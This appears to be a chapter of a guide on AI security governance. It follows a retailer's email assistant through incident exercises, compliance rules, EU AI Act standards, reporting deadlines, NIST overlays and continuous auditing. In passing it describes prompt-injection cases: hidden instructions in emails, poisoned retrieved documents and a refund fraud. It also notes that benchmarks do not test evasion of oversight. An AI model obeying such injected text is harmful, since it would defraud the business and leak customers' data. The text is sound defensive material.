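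| 45 minutes | The AI developer asks for the model version, the time and the full text of one faulty exchange. | What can the retailer send, and to whom? | Whether someone finds a real log entry with these details within ten minutes and removes personal data from it |
| 70 minutes | A journalist has a screenshot and wants a comment within the hour. | What does the retailer tell the public and the affected customers? | Who approves the statement, any unconfirmed claims in it, and whether anyone knows the legal reporting deadlines |

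The second event is specific to AI. If an instruction works on one reply in ten, five replies in a row will be normal 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so players who see five normal replies could conclude too early that the problem has gone away. The observer should note whether anyone points out that five replies are too few to show this.

The third event includes a small live test, because the players have to open the retailer's real logs instead of saying they would. After 90 minutes, the facilitator reveals the cause, and everyone spends the last half-hour discussing what happened.

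Suppose the deputy declares an incident after 12 minutes, but the programmer refuses to switch off the document search without the incident lead's permission. The analyst finds the passages that the assistant retrieved, but can't tell from the log who added them to the store. The only contact at the AI developer is a salesperson who has gone home for the weekend. The after-action report could require written authority for the deputy by Monday, an emergency contact within a week and the missing log field within two weeks. The next exercise should include an event that tests each of these changes, to check that someone made it.

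### What talking can't test

A tabletop exercise reveals unclear authority, missing logs and absent contacts because people have to explain their next step. But it can't show whether a technical control works. If the deputy decides to cut off the document store, the facilitator announces that the assistant can no longer search it. In reality, the software might keep using permissions it stored earlier, a mistake that ASD's ACSC and its partners describe in their guide for agents. To find out, the programmer has to cut off the store on a test copy and send more emails.

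A tabletop exercise also doesn't test whether players would notice an alert, because the facilitator announces it. The junior technician in Stevens and colleagues' study could have answered sensibly in such an exercise and still missed the alert 19 times at work. The retailer therefore also needs occasional unannounced drills. The fake refund it plants to measure detection times would be enough to start with.

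A drill covers only attacks its organisers thought of. The red team never considered an old tracking number, and anyone writing an exercise that month would probably have missed it too. Drills can still prepare staff for surprises if staff use them to practise decisions that many incidents require, such as stopping one tool while the others keep running.

### Do exercises reduce losses?

The evidence that organisations respond better to incidents if they run exercises is thin. Security Magazine reports on an IBM-sponsored survey by the Ponemon Institute. Companies that had incident response teams and tested their plans extensively spent an average of $1.2 million less on data breaches, presumably compared with companies that did neither. The figure combines having a team with testing a plan, so it gives no separate estimate for exercises. In the same survey, 74% of organisations had no plan,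 an improvised one or one that they applied inconsistently, so the companies that tested theirs extensively may have spent less because they were more careful in general.

Stevens and colleagues' drills are better evidence of what people do in an incident, but they involved only five employees, one of whom had also installed the monitoring. An insurer could run a stronger test by randomly choosing which clients hold a tabletop exercise this year and which wait until next year. If it then ran the same unannounced drill at all of them, the difference in response times between the two groups would show how much the exercise had helped.

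Until someone does this, the retailer has to weigh a small known cost against an uncertain benefit. An exercise that takes seven people two hours, plus a day of preparation, uses 22 working hours, or $1,100 at $50 an hour. That is almost as much as the retailer lost in the tracking-number fraud, so an exercise that prevented one such fraud a year would only just pay for itself. A leak of customers' addresses could cost far more, and the retailer has less experience of handling one, so it makes a better scenario than a repeat of the fraud.

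## How guidance is used in compliance

Most guidance on AI security is voluntary when it is published, but lawmakers, buyers, insurers and courts can later attach consequences to it without changing the text. The retailer, for example, can decide whether a $1,100 exercise is worth the money unless a customer, an insurer or a regulator insists on one.

### How voluntary advice becomes binding

Guidance affects compliance most directly when a law or government rule names a document. US federal agencies, for example, have to choose their security controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, although most private companies can ignore it. Laws can also reward companies that follow guidance. Since 2018, a company sued in Ohio over a data breach has had a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework such as NIST's. Texas's AI law, in force since January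 2026, offers a similar defence against the state's attorney general.

Large buyers can make security guidance mandatory for their suppliers by writing it into contracts. The British government has required Cyber Essentials certificates from some of its suppliers since 2014. The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, applies this approach to AI. Section 1512 requires the defence department to write a department-wide policy on AI security. Section 1513 requires it to develop a framework of AI security requirements, building on existing frameworks, and to add them to its contract rules. A company that sells a chatbot to the department may then have to follow guidance that remains optional when it sells the same chatbot to a retailer.

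An accredited body can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the company can then show many buyers the same certificate as evidence. The certificate covers how the company runs its AI work, so a buyer can't infer from it that a particular assistant resists prompt injection.

Insurers ask about controls before they sell a policy, and a company that answers incorrectly can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to the cancellation. If an insurer asks the retailer whether staff approve every payment its AI system proposes, the correct answer is no, because the payment software pays automatically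 when the courier confirms a loss.

Courts can use guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, concerned tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. In 1932 an appeals court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. In a later case the same judge, Learned Hand, suggested a formula. A defendant is negligent if

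cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose removing addresses from the retailer's saved emails would cost $2,000, and a leak has a 2% chance of happening and would do $200,000 of harm. The expected harm is $4,000, which is more than the cost of removal, so leaving the addresses in would be negligent. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely for AI systems, so a court is likely to rely on published guidance instead. *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity*, a commentary by lawyers on Mondaq, says that NIST's Cyber AI Profile is nonbinding but could become a benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. A guide that warns about an attack also makes it hard for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

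### The EU's security requirement

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Under Article 15(5), they must be resilient to outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against poisoned data and pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

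The retailer's assistant is probably not high-risk, since answering customers' emails is not among the uses the Act lists. A retailer with customers in the EU still has to tell them that they are dealing with an AI system. That duty took effect on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

The high-risk duties were due to start on the same day. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said, standards and guidelines had to be ready before the rules applied (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. These dates are fixed, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Reset* points out, so providers can't count on another postponement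 if the standards are late again.

### The standard behind Article 15

"Appropriate" and "resilient" are hard to test, and the EU leaves the detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard, then checks the result against the law. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"), according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers may use other methods but must show that these are good enough.

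The relevant text for Article 15(5) is CEN and CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). The consultation began on 7 May 2026, and CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. That would leave less than 11 months for the Commission's review and for companies to adapt before the first high-risk duties apply.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced a temporary measure that lets an AI standard skip the formal vote if the consultation goes well. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. This saves months, but if the cybersecurity standard skips the vote, its first edition could contain mistakes that reviewers have already reported.

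The draft is more useful to the retailer than its legal scope suggests, because companies can also apply it to systems that are not high-risk. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection. Its definition of data poisoning includes data that a system retrieves while running, so it covers the retailer's document store, which ETSI's narrower definition leaves out. For most kinds of attack, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. However, the clause on threats to generative AI is only about a page long, which seems short given how many products now depend on language models.

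The draft also has a clause on testing, which covers what the simulated attacker knows and what result counts as acceptable. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can substitute another measure, as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC state that the draft offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. The draft is more realistic than ETSI's requirement that systems "withstand" adversarial attacks, but it leaves a lot to the provider's judgement. For most high-risk uses, the provider also carries out its own conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements.

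ETSI's EN 304 223 has no such legal role so far. Estonia's standards body lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Providers can still use it to organise their security work, and buyers can write it into contracts. ETSI does not appear to have published TS 104 216, the companion document on assessing conformance. Until it does, two assessors can disagree about whether the same assistant conforms, and a supplier's claim to meet the standard is only as reliable as the evidence supplied with it.

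The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as connected devices and software. A high-risk AI system that is also such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it demonstrably meets those requirements. The first European standard supporting the act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

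### Deadlines for reporting incidents

An incident plan needs to list legal reporting deadlines as well as phone numbers. The main deadlines differ in who has to report and what event starts the reporting period.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after learning of the breach |
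| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that have signed it | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | 24 hours for a first warning about a flaw that attackers are exploiting |
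| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

In the retailer's tabletop exercise, a customer received a stranger's name and address on a Friday at 17:40. If the stranger lives in the EU and the retailer confirms the leak that evening, it has 72 hours, until Monday evening, to notify the data protection authority. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches. In most US states, a leaked name and postal address would not trigger the breach notification law, because these laws cover more sensitive details such as Social Security numbers.

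California's law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so neither the retailer nor most software companies have to report under it. The part of the law that covers incidents requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, whereas the EU code can require them to report the theft itself. This is a serious gap, because the harm may come months after the theft, when a warning is much less useful.

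### NIST's overlays and one control followed through

SP 800-53 contains general controls with blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay adapts these controls to one kind of system. NIST (2026) published an outline of its first AI overlay in January. The outline covers predictive AI and gives two examples, software that forecasts machine breakdowns and software that screens job applicants.

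Control RA-05, on scanning for vulnerabilities, changes as follows. The last row is the retailer's own version.

| Text | When to scan |
|---|---|
| General catalogue | At a frequency the organisation chooses, and when someone reports a new flaw that may affect the system |
| AI overlay | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses based on risk |
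| Retailer | Before switching models, before any change to a tool goes live, and every three months |

The overlay also advises organisations to consider scanning machine-learning libraries, which change often, and the files that make up a model. It links the control to attacks in NIST's taxonomy. Requiring a scan after a model change is a real improvement for AI systems, because a company that scans every January could otherwise replace its model in February and run it unexamined for 11 months. An auditor can check whether the company did this scan, but the overlay doesn't set an interval for regular scans, so the auditor has to accept almost any interval that the company can defend.

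NIST fills in a blank in only one of the outline's 11 worked examples, RA-05. In the other ten, it changes only the discussion that accompanies the control. None of the 11 changes the requirement itself. For instance, the discussion of least privilege, control AC-06, suggests giving services and monitoring agents their own identities instead of shared ones. Following that suggestion would have caught the database account that three of the retailer's tools once shared, but an organisation only has to "consider" it.

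NIST suggests examining inputs for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection. This may work for a program that predicts machine failures from sensor readings, but the suggestion shouldn't carry over to the later overlays for language models. For an assistant that reads emails, this is the comparison with SQL injection that David C of the NCSC called dangerous, because a forged approval is written in ordinary English.

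The retailer will have to wait for the overlays on generative AI and agents. NIST wants to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It intended to publish the first full draft by the end of June 2026, but in late October its project page still listed the January outline as the latest text. The overlays are also written for organisations that already have NIST's controls for moderate-risk systems in place, and those controls are a lot for a small shop to implement. NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so a small company can start with the scanning rule and ignore most of the rest.

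### Continuous auditing

An annual audit shows the state of a system at the time of the audit. If the AI developer replaces the retailer's model a week later, the audit report no longer describes the assistant in use. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) sets out a method, with steps A0 to A5, for repeating most of an audit automatically.

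| Step | Traditional audit | Continuous audit |
|---|---|---|
| A0, scope | The auditor identifies the requirements for each audit | The organisation keeps a standing list of requirements |
| A1, planning | The auditor plans what to examine | The organisation gives each requirement a metric, a threshold and a schedule that software can read |
| A2, evidence | Auditors interview staff and read documents | Software collects logs and test results |
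| A3, findings | Auditors judge the evidence | Software compares the results with the thresholds |
| A4, reporting | One report at the end | A report after each cycle, with an updated status |
| A5, follow-up | The auditor checks repairs separately | The next cycle shows whether the repair worked |

New cycles start on a schedule or after an event, such as a new model version or a security alert. People review the reports, and they approve the metrics again if the system or its requirements change significantly.

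The results can be used in three kinds of assessment. In a self-assessment, the provider reviews the report and records its own status. In a third-party assessment, an outside body examines the same evidence. In certification, a certification body can use the evidence to issue a certificate. ETSI suggests that the certification body's software could read the evidence continuously and renew or revoke a "living certificate" automatically. The AI Act does not require any of this, though ETSI expects future harmonised standards to call for continuous assessment.

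One of ETSI's worked examples resembles the retailer's assistant. An invented company wants to keep personal data out of the outputs and logs of an AI system that summarises support tickets and drafts replies. The company measures the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner finds personal data, and the limit is 0.5%. The scanner runs every week and whenever the company deploys a new version. In the sample report the share is 0.3%, so the system passes.

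The company's written requirement allows no readable personal data, which is stricter than its metric. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms. But scanners also miss real leaks. If this scanner raised no false alarms and caught 60% of real leaks, the true rate would be 0.5%, or 50 leaks in 10,000 entries, and the system would still pass comfortably. ETSI requires organisations to identify known sources of uncertainty in their measurements, but the sample report gives only a single figure.

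The choice of metric matters even more when somebody is trying to cheat. Suppose the retailer had monitored the share of automatic refunds for which the payment software found a lost parcel. Every refund in the tracking-number fraud would have met this condition, because the old number did belong to a lost parcel, so the status would have stayed green for all 19 days. A better metric would have been the share of refunds whose tracking number matched the one stored with the order. Under ETSI's method, the audited organisation leads the choice of metrics, so an outside auditor should spend more time on that choice than on the results.

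The method can also combine evidence from several suppliers. The retailer's software could request the latest assessment from the AI developer's system and include it in its own report. This would help with the rented model, which the retailer can't inspect, but only if the developer agrees to supply the results. ETSI also lists many prerequisites, including a monitoring infrastructure and an AI training programme for staff. A shop with two programmers could sensibly start with two automated checks: a nightly comparison of refunds and the refund test before each model change.

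### Does compliance bring security?

An organisation can follow a security standard exactly and still have security problems, although companies often treat a good audit result as proof of good security. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Rock Stevens, Josiah Dykstra and colleagues examined three US standards, for federal tax data, payment cards and the electric grid, and found 148 problems that could arise at an organisation that followed them literally. Experts at organisations that used the standards assessed 49 of these problems, confirmed that 36 existed in their own systems and considered another 10 plausible elsewhere.

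The test was deliberately literal. A competent security team would do more than a standard requires, but compliance experts told the researchers that organisations commonly use these standards as checklists. An easier problem to fix is that there was no clear process for reporting a flaw in a standard, so the researchers had mixed success in getting the publishers to respond. ETSI asks AI developers to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, and publishers of standards could do the same for their own texts.

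Keerthana Madhavan and colleagues applied a similar approach to AI in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). They audited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a British toolkit on AI and data protection, and the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI, and found 136 concerns. By their measure, NIST's framework leaves 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the British toolkit leaves 80% of the high-risk concerns unresolved. The main causes included vague processes and weak instructions for putting the advice into practice.

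These percentages are weaker evidence than the 36 confirmed problems in the earlier study, because they depend on how the researchers listed and scored the risks, and because none of the three documents is a detailed security standard. An organisation could meet NIST's framework and fill the gaps with SP 800-53. The finding is a problem mainly for a company that presents one of these documents as evidence that its system is secure, which is tempting because they are the best-known documents with "AI" in the title.

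What developers usually measure also differs from what regulators ask them to assess. The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, including loss of human control. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Matteo Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that concern EU regulators. More than half of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and none tested whether it could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

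A count of zero means that a developer can't satisfy the code by pointing to its scores on the common benchmarks, although developers do run separate, specialised tests for some of these abilities. The retailer's supplier can't rely on general test scores either, because its model may do very well in those tests and still follow instructions in a hidden paragraph of an email.

Defenders of compliance reply that it is meant to set a minimum standard, not to stop every attack, and that it helps security staff argue for funding they would otherwise not get. This is a good argument, and Stevens and colleagues also describe compliance programmes as powerful tools for protecting organisations. A programmer who asks for two weeks to improve the refund logs may be turned down in favour of a new sales feature, but she is more likely to get the time if the insurer won't renew the policy without the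 improvements. A minimum standard also protects people who never chose the supplier, such as the customers whose addresses are in the document store.

Minimum requirements help most at companies that would otherwise do little, but voluntary schemes such as Cyber Essentials tend to attract careful companies. Mandatory rules reach the rest but also take up careful companies' time. If the retailer's two programmers spend 60 hours a year preparing evidence for auditors, they have 60 fewer hours to test the assistant by attacking it. They can recover some of that time by using records that the tests produce anyway. An auditor would learn more from a dated log of 300 refund emails, with the model version and the number of payments, than from a signed statement that the company tests its systems regularly.
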